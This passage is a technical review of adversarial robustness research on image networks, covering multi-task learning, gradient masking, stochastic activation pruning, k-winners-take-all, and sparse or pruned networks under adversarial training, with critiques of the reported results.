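Mao and colleagues could answer that the Luxembourg team weighted the tasks equally, which lets the auxiliary task shape the shared layers as much as the main one does. Mao and colleagues gave auxiliary tasks a weight of 0.1 or less. However, they chose their Taskonomy weights by the results under attack, and the Luxembourg team could object that this favoured the multi-task networks. Testing both weightings against the same attack would show how much of the difference in results comes from the weights.

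The datasets differ too. Mao and colleagues used Cityscapes alongside Taskonomy. An earlier version of *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* explains that the team avoided Cityscapes because its images vary less and networks trained on such datasets are vulnerable even to single-task attacks.

### Measuring damage relative to the clean error

To compare tasks as different as depth estimation and segmentation, the Luxembourg team used a measure called relative task vulnerability:

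v = average of (error under attack − clean error) / clean error.

A value of 5 means the attack makes the error six times as large. Because the clean error is in the denominator, a network that does well on clean images can look fragile. If two networks both have an error of 0.50 under attack but have clean errors of 0.02 and 0.05, their vulnerabilities are 24 and 9, although their outputs under attack are equally bad. The measure also averages the ratio over images, so a few images with almost no clean error can dominate it. If 99 images have a ratio of 5 and one has a ratio of 1,000, the average is about 15.

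A network can score better under attack and still have a higher relative vulnerability. When Mao and colleagues added image reconstruction to segmentation on Cityscapes, the mIoU rose from 10.15 to 11.22 under 100-step PGD and from 48.58 to 49.61 on clean images. If the error is 100 minus the mIoU, the relative vulnerability also rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.76.

For segmentation, the measure also has an upper limit because the error can't exceed 1. A network with a clean error of 0.53 reaches a vulnerability of about 0.9 when the attack leaves no correct overlap. The team's segmentation figures under its stronger attacks all fall between 0.88 and 0.94, which suggests that those attacks destroyed nearly every network's output and that the remaining differences mostly reflect the networks' different clean errors.

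### Five tasks under two attacks

The paper gives detailed results for five tasks, each trained alone and with each of the others. The two depth tasks measure distance along the camera's axis and in a straight line (Euclidean depth). The task list calls the last task edge occlusion, and a figure caption calls it edge detection. These are the relative vulnerabilities when the attacker targeted only the main task under PGD, and the corresponding figures for Auto-PGD:

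| Main task | PGD, alone | PGD, with a second task | Auto-PGD, alone | Auto-PGD, with a second task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Segmentation | 0.82 | 0.86 to 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.88 to 0.92 |
| Depth | 5.61 | 5.28 to 6.88 | 23.88 | 13.50 to 24.98 |
| Euclidean depth | 6.40 | 5.93 to 8.31 | 20.15 | 15.08 to 26.00 |
| Surface normals | 10.82 | 7.43 to 9.48 | 19.02 | 12.99 to 17.76 |
| Edge detection | 22.57 | 12.93 to 19.29 | 81.77 | 135.4 to 171.8 |

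Adding any second task made edge detection less vulnerable to PGD but more vulnerable to Auto-PGD. Surface normal prediction became less vulnerable to both attacks, whichever task was added.

A change in clean error can't explain the reversal for edge detection, because each network's clean error doesn't depend on the attack. Switching from PGD to Auto-PGD made the error about 3.5 times as large in the single-task edge network, but 8 to 10 times as large in the multi-task ones. PGD had therefore missed much more of the possible damage in the multi-task networks than in the single-task one, which is a sign of gradient masking. There is no such sign for surface normals, where the same switch made the error 1.7 to 1.8 times as large in all five networks.

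The results for depth best support the view that the choice of task matters. Under Auto-PGD, both depth tasks became less vulnerable when trained with segmentation or with each other, and more vulnerable when trained with surface normals or edge detection. Some of these differences are within the noise. The tables give two Auto-PGD figures for each single-task network, one under equal weights and one under tuned weights. These should match, because a single task has nothing to be weighted against, but for edge detection they are 81.77 and 68.06. A difference as small as that between 23.88 for depth alone and 24.10 for depth with normals therefore means nothing, but the rise when depth is trained with edge detection is well beyond this noise.

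The paper's summaries don't always match its tables. It states that, under ℓ∞ attacks, no single-task network was more vulnerable than the multi-task networks with the same main task, but the PGD figures for normals and edges show the opposite. It also states that every task had at least one partner that made it less vulnerable under the stronger attacks, but edge detection had none under Auto-PGD.

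### Marginal vulnerability

To explain why some tasks help and others don't, the Luxembourg team defined the marginal vulnerability of a task. An attacker raises the joint loss of N tasks, then attacks N + 1 tasks instead. The marginal vulnerability is the difference between the two average rises in loss. For equally weighted tasks and small changes, the team proved that it is at most

ε · (average ‖r_new‖ + largest average ‖rᵢ‖ among the existing tasks),

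where r is again the gradient of a task's loss. The number of tasks does not appear. The bound depends only on how sensitive the new task is and how sensitive the weakest existing task is, and the team concluded that these matter more than the number of tasks.

An upper bound can't show that adding a sensitive task does harm, and this one is very loose. If the joint loss is an average and R is the combined gradient of the existing tasks, the triangle inequality limits the change in the length of R to at most

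(‖r_new‖ − ‖R‖) / (N + 1).

Suppose four tasks have an average gradient of length 1, and the most sensitive of them has a gradient of length 2. Adding a task with a gradient of length 0.5 must lower vulnerability by at least 0.1ε, whereas the team's bound allows it to rise by up to 2.5ε. This sharper limit supports part of the team's view, since a new task can raise vulnerability only if its gradient is longer than the current average gradient. But the number of tasks also matters, because each new task changes the average less than the one before.

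To test the idea, the team trained a network on five tasks and then attacked one task, then two, and so on up to all five. Attacking more tasks often raised the joint loss further, with the biggest increases when segmentation was added. Part of this may be because the paper defines the joint loss as a weighted sum. If the loss weights stay fixed, the sum tends to grow as tasks are added, even when their gradients are unrelated. The network's parameters also stay fixed throughout, so the experiment can't show how training on an extra task affects the others.

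Segmentation was the best auxiliary task for surface normals under both PGD and Auto-PGD, cutting their vulnerability by about a third. For edge detection, it was the best under PGD and the least harmful under Auto-PGD. By the team's reasoning, it should be a poor choice, because it added most to the joint vulnerability. Marginal vulnerability describes attacks on several outputs at once, and a developer can't use it to tell which extra task will protect a main one.

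### Weighting the tasks as a defence

The Luxembourg team next changed the weights of the tasks in the training loss, using values that Taskonomy's creators had tuned for clean performance. These weights stop any one task from dominating training. This looked like a strong defence against PGD. The weighted network was less vulnerable than the equally weighted one in all 20 pairings of a main and an auxiliary task, whether the attacker targeted one task or both. For depth trained with segmentation, vulnerability to a single-task attack fell from 5.74 to 1.25.

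The advantage disappeared under Auto-PGD. The weighted networks were less vulnerable in 11 of the 20 pairings, more vulnerable in eight and equally vulnerable in one. The figure for depth trained with segmentation rose from 17.17 to 18.27. The team attributes the apparent protection to gradient masking, the flaw behind the failure of defensive distillation.

The team also suggests that PGD concentrates on the dominant task and that the new weights reduce this dominance. This could explain the results of attacks on both tasks together, but it can't explain those of single-task attacks, because multiplying one task's loss by a constant doesn't change the sign of its gradient and therefore doesn't change PGD's steps.

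The team also designed an adaptive attack, the weighted gradient attack (WGD). At each step, WGD weights each task's gradient by the ratio of the task's current loss to its starting loss, divided by the average of that ratio over all tasks. This is meant to stop the attack from neglecting tasks that contribute little to the joint loss. Against WGD, the weighted networks again did no better overall than the equally weighted ones.

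But the formula seems to defeat its purpose. If one task's loss has tripled and another's hasn't moved, their ratios are 3 and 1, and their weights are 1.5 and 0.5. The attack then concentrates on the task it has already damaged. The idea came from a training method in which a falling loss means progress, but an attacker wants the loss to rise. Zhang and colleagues make the same criticism, and their balanced attack did more damage than WGD at every budget they tried on NYUv2.

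The weighting can't be the main reason WGD was a stronger attack than PGD. With only one task the weight is always 1, yet the single-task edge network's vulnerability was 22.57 under PGD and 90.19 under WGD. Some other difference, such as the number or size of the steps, must explain that increase. The PGD results probably overstated the robustness of both single-task and multi-task networks.

A defender has to plan for the most effective attack. Under the most damaging of PGD, Auto-PGD and WGD for each equally weighted network, adding a second task reduced vulnerability in eight of the 20 pairings: all four for surface normals, two for each depth task, and none for segmentation or edge detection.

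### Cheap ways to choose tasks

Training and attacking a network for every combination of tasks takes a lot of computation, so the team looked for predictors of vulnerability that require less. The vulnerability of networks trained for 50 epochs had a correlation of 0.55 with that of networks trained for 150. The correlation between a ResNet18's vulnerability and a ResNet50's was 0.94. Performance on clean images was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.98. The team recommends ResNet18 vulnerability and clean-image performance as reliable guides.

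These correlations are less useful than they look. The reported p-values are consistent with a sample of 25, one for each combination in a five-by-five grid of main and auxiliary tasks. Most of the variation in such a grid is between main tasks, since edge detection is always far more vulnerable than segmentation on this measure. Replacing each PGD figure with the average for its main task gives a correlation of 0.96 with the real figures, without using any information about the auxiliary task. But a developer already knows the main task and wants to choose an auxiliary task for it. Computing the correlation separately for each main task would show whether the proxies can help with that choice. Clean performance also has an advantage as a predictor, because the measure it predicts includes the clean error.

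### Later attacks on multi-task networks

Attacks published since then have mostly dealt with tasks whose gradients differ in size. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) studies attacks with several goals, such as fooling several networks with one image. It reports that the goals' gradients tended to point in similar directions but differed hugely in strength, so the difficulty was that some goals dominated the others. This counts against a defence that relies on conflicting gradients, although the gradients of separate networks trained for the same task may well agree more than those of different tasks. *Robust Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks Using Min-Max Optimization* describes an attack that keeps shifting weight to the task it is damaging least, which is the reverse of what WGD does. This made the attack more effective on the task it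 damaged least.

Zhang and colleagues also searched a grid for the best fixed task weights for each of 25 networks on NYUv2. Their balanced attack beat the best fixed weights in 49 of 50 comparisons. The search usually put 80% of the weight on depth. In the network with a fully shared backbone, attacking depth alone with Auto-PGD worsened the three tasks' scores by an average of 134%, compared with 109% for the balanced attack. Depth errors can grow without limit, so a large error on that one task can dominate an average of relative changes.

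Zhang and colleagues tested how far an attack spreads through shared layers. They attacked one task and measured the damage to the others as a percentage of the damage to the target. When the target was segmentation, the figure was 2% for separate networks and 46% for a fully shared one. It rose from 17% to 53% for surface normals, and from 10% to 15% for depth. *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) studies cross-task attacks, which damage a target task indirectly by attacking the others.

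However, tasks that share a network don't necessarily fail together. *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proposes a method for degrading a chosen task while preserving the rest. Such an attack might corrupt a car's depth estimates while its segmentation still looks normal, so a user couldn't rely on the other outputs to reveal it.

Zhang and colleagues adversarially trained the fully shared network on attacks against one task or against all three. The balanced attack worsened the undefended network's scores by 89% on average, compared with 17% after training against all tasks together and 29% after training against surface normals alone. The choice of task therefore matters in adversarial training too. However, the percentages for the trained networks are measured from lower clean scores. Training on balanced attacks cut the segmentation score on clean images from 25.9 to 15.7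 mIoU.

### Guided adversarial training

Ghamizi later built a defence around well-chosen tasks with Zhang and other colleagues (*GAT*, 2023). Their method, guided adversarial training, attaches a decoder for each auxiliary task to the second-to-last layer of an ordinary classifier. For each batch, PGD attacks only the main task. The training program then computes every task's loss on the clean and attacked images and updates the shared layers using a weighted combination of these losses. After training, the developer removes the extra decoders.

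An algorithm recalculates the weights for every batch to find a direction that lowers all the losses at once. The training loss also includes a penalty on the relationship between the tasks' gradients. For two gradients of equal length at an angle φ, the penalty reduces to (1 − cos φ)², which is 0 when they point the same way and 4 when they are opposed. The penalty therefore favours tasks whose gradients agree, whereas Mao and colleagues' theorem predicts the most protection when gradients disagree. In one CIFAR-10 network, the penalty raised robust accuracy from 44.3% to 48.4% but cut clean accuracy by almost ten points.

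The CIFAR-10 experiments used three auxiliary tasks. In the jigsaw task, the network has to work out how the program shuffled 16 pieces of the image. In the rotation task it predicts how far the image has been turned, and in the macro task it says whether the image shows a vehicle or an animal. The networks were ResNet-50s, attacked at 8/255:

| Auxiliary tasks | Robust accuracy, 10-step PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
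| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.1% | 27.0% |
| Jigsaw | 33.0% | 29.6% |
| Rotation | 36.1% | 13.8% |
| Macro | 48.4% | 32.5% |
| Jigsaw and rotation | 35.5% | not reported |
| Jigsaw and macro | 16.1% | not reported |
| Rotation and macro | 56.2% | not reported |
| All three | 28.2% | not reported |

The PGD column is the clearest evidence that the choice of tasks matters more than their number. The best and worst results both came from networks with two auxiliary tasks, and adding the jigsaw task to the best pair halved robust accuracy. Mao and colleagues could point out that the best network still learned three tasks in total. But rotation lowered robustness as the only auxiliary task and raised it when combined with macro, so testing tasks one at a time would not have revealed the best pair.

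AutoAttack reduces the macro task's gain from 9.3 points to 5.5, and there is no AutoAttack figure for the best network. On a wider network, WideResNet-28-10, the macro task gained four points under PGD but lost almost two under AutoAttack. The jigsaw network's figures also can't be right as they stand, because its robust accuracy is 23.0% under Auto-PGD but 29.6% under AutoAttack, which includes Auto-PGD and so should never give a higher figure at the same settings.

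The macro task's gain also depends on how the losses are weighted. With equal weights, the macro network had 32.2% robust accuracy under PGD, less than the network with no auxiliary task. The weighting algorithm balances clean and adversarial losses as well as tasks, so it could also be applied to the single-task baseline, which has both kinds of loss. That would separate the benefit of the extra task from the benefit of better weights.

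The best task can change with the amount of training data. Adding rotation as an auxiliary task raised robust accuracy under PGD from 12.5% to 39.2% with 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, but lowered it from 33.7% to 16.6% with 50%. The large gain under PGD may not be real, because the AutoAttack results for the 10% setting are 14.3% without an auxiliary task and 11.6% with rotation. However, the paper describes more than one way of training on reduced data, so the PGD and AutoAttack results may come from different networks.

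Ghamizi and colleagues also trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a random X-ray with the disease above one without it, so guessing gives 50%. Under attack at 4/255, adding the auxiliary task of predicting the patient's gender raised the AUC for atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung) from 50% to 83%, but lowered it for edema (fluid in the lungs) from 56% to 31%. Twelve of the 18 combinations of disease and auxiliary task did better than the single-task network. The baselines were poor, with clean AUCs of only 52% to 59%, and several networks scored higher under attack than on clean images, which suggests a weak attack or noisy measurements.

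In a final experiment, Ghamizi and colleagues transferred attacks between normally trained CIFAR-10 networks. Adversarial examples made on a single-task network fooled a network also trained on the rotation task 85% of the time, while those made on the rotation network fooled the single-task network only 38% of the time. Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that multi-task training by itself leaves the same vulnerable regions in place and only makes them harder for gradient-based attacks to find.

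## Whether the gains survive stronger attacks

A weak attack makes any network look more robust than it is. This biases a comparison if the attack is much weaker against one network than the other, which sparse activations can cause. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. Seven of them appeared robust because their gradients misled the attacker. The paper's attacks completely defeated six of those seven, including one that works by setting activations to zero.

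### How sparse activations can mislead an attack

Athalye and colleagues call gradient masking "obfuscated gradients" when a defence's design makes it unavoidable. Some gradients are shattered, meaning they are missing or wrong, for instance because the output jumps when the input barely changes. A layer that keeps only its largest activations has this problem whenever two activations near the cut-off swap places. Other gradients are random. If a layer switches off units at random, a gradient computed on one run may not describe the next.

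Gradients can also vanish, because a ReLU unit that is off passes no gradient back to the image, even if a slight change to the image would switch it on. If a whole layer is off, the gradient is exactly zero. Missing gradients could affect ordinary sparse networks too. In the LeNet-5 that Guo and colleagues trained with a penalty on activations, 97.5% of the units feeding the last layer were off. FGSM computes the gradient only once, so it doesn't account for what those units would do after switching on, but an attack with many steps recomputes the gradient as they switch on.

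Retraining a pruned network might also make it so confident in the right answer that the loss saturates and its gradient becomes very small. Under ℓ∞, FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so saturation weakens these attacks only if the gradient rounds to zero, as it did in the network that Croce and Hein tested.

### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, proposed switching off activations at random in a network that has already been trained. In each layer, the program draws activation j with probability

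pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σ|hᵢ|,

where hⱼ is its value. It draws r times with replacement and sets every activation that it never drew to zero. It divides the others by 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ, the chance of drawing activation j at least once, which keeps the average of each activation unchanged. With activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and four draws, the largest survives 87% of the time and the smallest 34% of the time. When the smallest does survive, its value rises from 1 to about 2.9.

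They tested a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with an iterative attack that took one step for each 1/255 of the budget and averaged the gradient over ten random runs at every step. With a budget of 4/255, the attack cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 89.8% to 31.0%, but accuracy with stochastic activation pruning fell only from 83.3% to 76.7%.

In the same experiment, adversarial examples made on the ordinary network cut the defended network's accuracy to 50.8%. An attacker who ignored the defence therefore did far more damage than one who took it into account, which was a warning sign. Dhillon and colleagues noticed the difference and explained that attacks on the defended network were noisier and took much more computation.

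Athalye and colleagues re-tested the defence on CIFAR-10 and reduced accuracy to 9% at ε = 0.015 (slightly less than 4/255) and to 0% at 0.031. When they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in each of ten random runs, accuracy at 0.031 was still below 10%.

Athalye and colleagues attribute the original result to attacks that took a single step and used one random sample of the gradient. But Dhillon and colleagues' iterative attack had also averaged ten samples, so averaging can't explain the whole difference. The number of steps probably matters more. The original attack took only four steps at 4/255, whereas Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000. They also fixed a numerical fault in the defence, which divided by numbers close to zero and made the gradients explode. The two groups also used different networks, so the drop from 76.7% to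 9% doesn't measure the attack's improvement exactly.

The numerical fault may explain why stochastic activation pruning did better than the other random methods Dhillon and colleagues tried, which were dropout, random noise on weights or activations, and random removal of weights. They didn't know the reason. All of these methods make the gradient random, but only stochastic activation pruning divides by numbers that depend on the input, and that division could disturb the attacker's gradient.

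They also removed the smallest weights permanently, without retraining. Lightly pruned networks behaved much like the original under attack, and heavier pruning quickly reduced clean accuracy. Fixed sparsity therefore gave no protection in their experiments. The apparent protection came with random sparsity, and most of it disappeared under a better attack.

### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, tried to break the gradient so that adversarial examples would be hard to find, though still present. They replaced ReLU with an activation function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. In their most robust networks, k was a tenth of the layer's size.

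Suppose a layer keeps only its k = 2 largest activations. Its activations are 5, 3.00 and 2.99, and a unit in the next layer gives them weights 1, 2 and −2. The third activation is switched off, so the unit receives 5 + 6 = 11. If a tiny change to the image raises the third activation to 3.01, it replaces the second, and the unit receives 5 − 6.02 = −1.02. With ReLU, all three activations would stay on, and the unit's input would move only from 5.02 to 4.98. The gradient before the swap does not reflect the jump. Xiao and colleagues proved that, in a wide enough layer, even small changes to the input are very likely to alter which units stay on.

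Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested the released ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Activation | Training | Original robust accuracy | Re-tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | Ordinary | 0.0% | not re-tested |
| k-winners-take-all | Ordinary | 13.1% | 0% |
| ReLU | Adversarial | 43.6% | not re-tested |
| k-winners-take-all | Adversarial | 50.7% | 0.16% |

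They first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. A plot of the loss near a clean image showed flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even for changes of less than 0.1%, so the slopes PGD followed held only over tiny distances. Their final attack took 100 steps, each time using 20,000 random perturbations to estimate the average slope over a wider region.

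That comes to about two million perturbed copies of every image. Athalye and colleagues reject the argument that a defence has practical value because attacking it takes so much computation, since making an attack slower to run doesn't make a network more robust. I think they are right as far as the dispute over sparsity is concerned, because these networks respond more to small changes, while sparse networks are claimed to respond less. The defence could arguably still have some practical value, especially against someone who can only submit a limited number of images.

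The adversarially trained network scored far below the 43.6% originally reported for its ReLU counterpart. Adversarial training depends on an attack that finds adversarial examples. If the activation function defeats that attack, the network learns to resist only weak perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences lowered robustness in this way when combined with adversarial training.

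Xiao and colleagues found that black-box attacks did not beat white-box ones. But their black-box attacks only transferred adversarial examples from other networks, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time. Such attacks can't disprove a claim of 13% robust accuracy. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also criticises the test for leaving out an attacker who has the training data and can query the network.

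Xiao and colleagues also reported the lowest accuracy under any single attack, which can overstate robustness. If one attack succeeds on half of the images and another succeeds on the other half, accuracy is 50% under each, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every image. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the most effective attack separately for each image.

These two failures don't show that all robustness gains from activation sparsity are illusory. Guo and colleagues' networks used ordinary ReLU units, with no randomness or discontinuities. They might still mask gradients, but their design doesn't guarantee it.

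### The warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of the gradients:

- One-step attacks do more damage than iterative attacks.
- Black-box attacks do more damage than white-box attacks.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget still fail on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

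They warn that the list may not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise researchers for treating it as a sufficient test anyway. A defence that shows none of these signs may still mask its gradients. Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 published defences, almost all of which their designers had tested with adaptive attacks, and concluded that no automatic procedure can replace an attack tailored to the defence.

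Pruning without adversarial training has often not been tested against stronger attacks. A review by Pavlitska and colleagues lists eight papers on pruning and robustness, six of which used PGD. The other two, by Guo and colleagues and by Jordao and Pedrini, are the only two that found pruning alone helpful.

Two of Guo and colleagues' four attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, are iterative, but both work in the ℓ2 norm. Their ℓ∞ attacks each followed a single gradient, so the results don't show whether more steps would have done more damage. They ran no black-box attack. They also calculated CLEVER scores, which estimate, without running an attack, how large a change the network can tolerate. But these scores rely on gradients at sampled points, so gradient masking could distort them too.

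Their paper reports that the ResNets resisted some DeepFool attacks, and that for those images the steps after the first had little effect. This does resemble a warning sign, because DeepFool does not limit the size of the perturbation and so should eventually change every prediction. But these failures would bias the comparison only if they were more common in the pruned networks than in the dense ones.

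Mao and colleagues tested their networks more thoroughly. PGD did much more damage than FGSM to every Cityscapes network, so the first sign is absent. They didn't include black-box attacks or random sampling among their tests. They did vary the number of PGD steps, which shows how far the benefit of an extra task depends on stopping early. These are the results of single-task attacks at 4/255, with segmentation measured by mIoU:

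| PGD steps | Segmentation alone | With reconstruction | Gain | Depth error alone | With segmentation | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 13.04 | 14.76 | 1.72 | 6.96 | 6.15 | 12% |
| 20 | 11.41 | 12.79 | 1.38 | 8.81 | 7.70 | 13% |
| 50 | 10.49 | 11.68 | 1.19 | 10.23 | 9.07 | 11% |
| 100 | 10.15 | 11.22 | 1.07 | 10.80 | 9.69 | 10% |

The gain from adding reconstruction shrinks by more than a third as the attack gets longer, and ends close to the 1.03-point difference on clean images. In a ten-step test alone, reconstruction would have looked like a modest defence. The benefit for depth is steadier, although the depth errors were still rising at 100 steps. The gain from adding both depth and reconstruction to segmentation is also steady, at 1.44 points after 10 steps and 1.37 after 100.

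Running the same attack for more steps does not always show whether a gain in robustness is real. In the Luxembourg team's tests, edge detection with a second task looked safer under PGD but was more vulnerable under Auto-PGD. Mao and colleagues' results are more credible where the extra tasks held up against longer attacks, but even those results still need to be tested with a different kind of attack.

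### What accuracy at one budget hides

A strong attack can also be uninformative if its budget is too large. Wang and colleagues' PGD attack on normally trained MNIST networks fooled the full and pruned versions almost completely, so it can't show whether pruning helped or harmed robustness. A robustness curve would show how quickly each network's accuracy fell to zero. It would also reveal two of the warning signs, since accuracy should keep falling as the budget grows and eventually reach zero. Tramèr and colleagues note that the k-winners-take-all paper had no such plot, which made the masking harder to spot.

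Even a robustness curve shows only whether at least one adversarial example exists within each budget, so a defence that removed 99% of the adversarial examples around every image would leave robust accuracy unchanged.

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, proposed a measure that would detect the difference. Their "adversarial sparsity" measures how thinly adversarial examples are scattered around an input, so a higher value means a more robust network. It is unrelated to zeros in the network. For an ℓ∞ attacker, they start with a random pattern that moves every input value up or down by ε. They then use PGD to change m randomly chosen values of the pattern, and search for the smallest m that fools the network. The score is the average of this m over 100 random patterns. For ℓ2, they measure how far the attack must turn away from a random direction.

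On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, an undefended ResNet-18 scored 57 out of a possible 3,072, so an attacker who starts from random noise needs to control fewer than 2% of the values. The same architecture scored 277 after adversarial training with PGD.

The measure can distinguish defences that help a little from those that do nothing. Olivier and Raj tested several defences that process the image before classifying it, all of which have 0% robust accuracy under strong attacks. JPEG compression raised the ℓ∞ score from 57 to 81, and smoothing the image raised it to 78. Neither raised the ℓ2 score. Some of these defences therefore remove adversarial examples, but not enough to stop a strong attack.

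If a pruned network's advantage under FGSM disappears under PGD, the network could still have fewer adversarial examples than the dense one, or it could have just as many that FGSM missed. Olivier and Raj did not test pruned or multi-task networks, but their measure could distinguish the two explanations.

The measure has two limits. The search uses PGD, so masked gradients would inflate the score. It also covers only images on which an attack already fools the network. A more robust network may have only its most vulnerable images left in that group, and so get a lower score. One large network with 66% robust accuracy scored 202, while the smaller network, with 47%, scored 277. The measure is most useful for comparing networks with similar robust accuracy, such as two with none.

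Olivier and Raj also found that the way a network is trained on ordinary images can change the score. Training on images made from pieces of several others raised it from 57 to 105, more than any of the preprocessing defences did, although robust accuracy stayed at zero. Jordao and Pedrini fine-tuned their pruned networks on augmented images. If the unpruned networks had less of that training, the difference could account for some of the gain that Jordao and Pedrini credit to pruning.

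## Whether sparse networks beat dense ones after adversarial training

Researchers who agree on the attack can still disagree about whether sparsity helps, because they compare sparse networks with different baselines. Comparing a pruned network with the dense network it came from shows what the network loses through pruning. Comparing it with a small dense network that has the same number of weights shows whether a developer with limited memory should prune a large network or train a small one. Researchers can also make a dense network wider and sparser while keeping its number of weights fixed, which separates the effects of sparsity and size.

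### Pruned networks against large and small dense ones

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, combined pruning with adversarial training. Their method alternates between adversarial training and finding the nearest network that is sparse enough, with a penalty that pulls the two together. They pruned whole filters from a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and also trained narrower networks from scratch. All the networks had adversarial training, and PGD attacked them at 8/255:

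| Width | How it was made | Clean | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | Trained from scratch | 82.7% | 49.3% |
| Half | Pruned from full width | 81.8% | 48.0% |
| Half | Trained from scratch | 77.3% | 47.3% |
| Quarter | Pruned from full width | 78.9% | 47.2% |
| Quarter | Trained from scratch | 77.4% | 45.0% |
| Sixteenth | Pruned from full width | 64.2% | 38.0% |
| Sixteenth | Trained from scratch | 57.2% | 34.4% |

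The pruned quarter-width network is two points less robust than the full network and two points more robust than the small one. *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* (2021) therefore concludes from Ye and colleagues' work that robustness falls as compression increases, but that a pruned large network is more robust than an unpruned network of similar size.

However, the pruning removed whole filters, so the two quarter-width networks have the same architecture and neither is sparser. The pruned one is more robust because it began as a large network, so the result supports training large networks first but provides little evidence about sparsity.

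The difference was extreme on MNIST. After adversarial training from scratch, the smallest network had 11.35% accuracy with or without an attack, the same as labeling every digit a 1. Ye and colleagues tried seven initialization methods with ten random seeds each, and training almost always got stuck. But when they pruned a network eight times as wide down to the same size, it had 92.2% accuracy under PGD. A small network can therefore be robust even if adversarially training it from scratch fails. The extra capacity that Mądry and colleagues found necessary may be needed mainly during training.

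Ye and colleagues took some care in training the small networks, doubling the training time if the loss was still falling at the end. But they chose which version of each network to report by its loss on the test images, so all of these figures are probably a little too high.

### Wider and sparser with the same number of weights

Timpl, Entezari and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the effect of sparsity on neural networks robustness*, suspected that pruned networks lose robustness because they are smaller, not because they are sparse. They widened networks while removing connections at random, so that the number of weights stayed the same. For the fully connected architecture, the smallest network had 128 hidden units and all of its possible connections, and the widest had 32,768 units and about 0.4% of its possible connections.

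Accuracy under FGSM, PGD and Auto-PGD rose as the networks became wider and sparser, then fell when very few connections remained between layers. Timpl and colleagues conclude that compressed networks lose robustness because they have less capacity. But they report no adversarial training and no perturbation budget, and they show the attack results only as plots. Clean accuracy often rose with width too, which could account for some of the gain under attack.

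Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Sparsity Winning Twice*, made a similar comparison with adversarially trained networks. They compared sparse ResNet-18s with small dense networks that had the same number of weights. Some of the sparse networks lost connections purely at random. Others also lost them at random, but with a separate quota for each layer, calculated in advance. A third method, Flying Bird, keeps changing the connections during training: it regularly drops the smallest weights and adds connections where the loss gradient is largest. These are the CIFAR-10 results under 20-step PGD at 8/255:

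| Weights remaining | Small dense | Random | Random with layer quotas | Flying Bird |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 49.0% | 49.3% | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| 10% | 46.8% | 47.1% | 49.7% | 51.0% |
| 5% | 46.0% | 45.6% | 48.8% | 49.6% |

The full dense network scored 51.1%. Purely random sparsity was no better than a small dense network, which counts against the idea that being wide and sparse is an advantage in itself. But on CIFAR-100 it did slightly better, by 1.5 points with 20% of the weights and 0.5 points with 10%.

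Setting a quota of weights for each layer added two to three points on CIFAR-10, although the connections within each layer were still chosen at random. Most of the benefit therefore came from deciding how many weights each layer should keep. The sparse networks also perform more operations than dense ones with the same number of weights, because a convolutional layer uses each weight at many positions in the image. With 20% of the weights, the network with layer quotas needed 3.4 times as many operations per image as the small dense one.

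### How HYDRA learns which weights to keep

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, argue against simply removing the smallest weights, because a weight can be small and still matter for robustness. Their method learns which weights to keep:

1. Train a dense network adversarially.
2. Give every weight a score proportional to the weight itself, so that large weights start with large scores.
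3. Freeze the weights. For each batch of images, switch on only the weights with the largest scores, ignoring sign, and attack the resulting sparse network with PGD.
4. Use the loss on the attacked images to update all the scores, including those of the weights that are off.
5. After 20 epochs, delete every weight whose score is too low, and fine-tune the rest with adversarial training.

An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so in step 4 HYDRA treats the switch as if its value rose one-for-one with the score. The gradient for a score is then the weight multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to the product of the weight and its switch. Suppose a weight of 0.2 is off, and the loss gradient at its position is −3. The gradient for its score is 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6, so the update raises the score. If updates keep raising it, the score overtakes that of a weight that is on, and the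 0.2 weight switches on.

On CIFAR-10, Sehwag and colleagues compared HYDRA with removing the smallest weights and with training a compact network from scratch. The network was a VGG16, and the attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts:

| Weights removed | Trained from scratch | Smallest removed | HYDRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 45.6% | 47.7% | 49.5% |
| 95% | 42.3% | 45.2% | 48.7% |
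| 99% | 24.6% | 34.1% | 41.7% |

HYDRA beats the compact network at every sparsity level but never beats the dense one, which had 51.9%. The starting scores matter a lot. With random starting scores, HYDRA had at most 45.2% at 90% sparsity, worse than removing the smallest weights.

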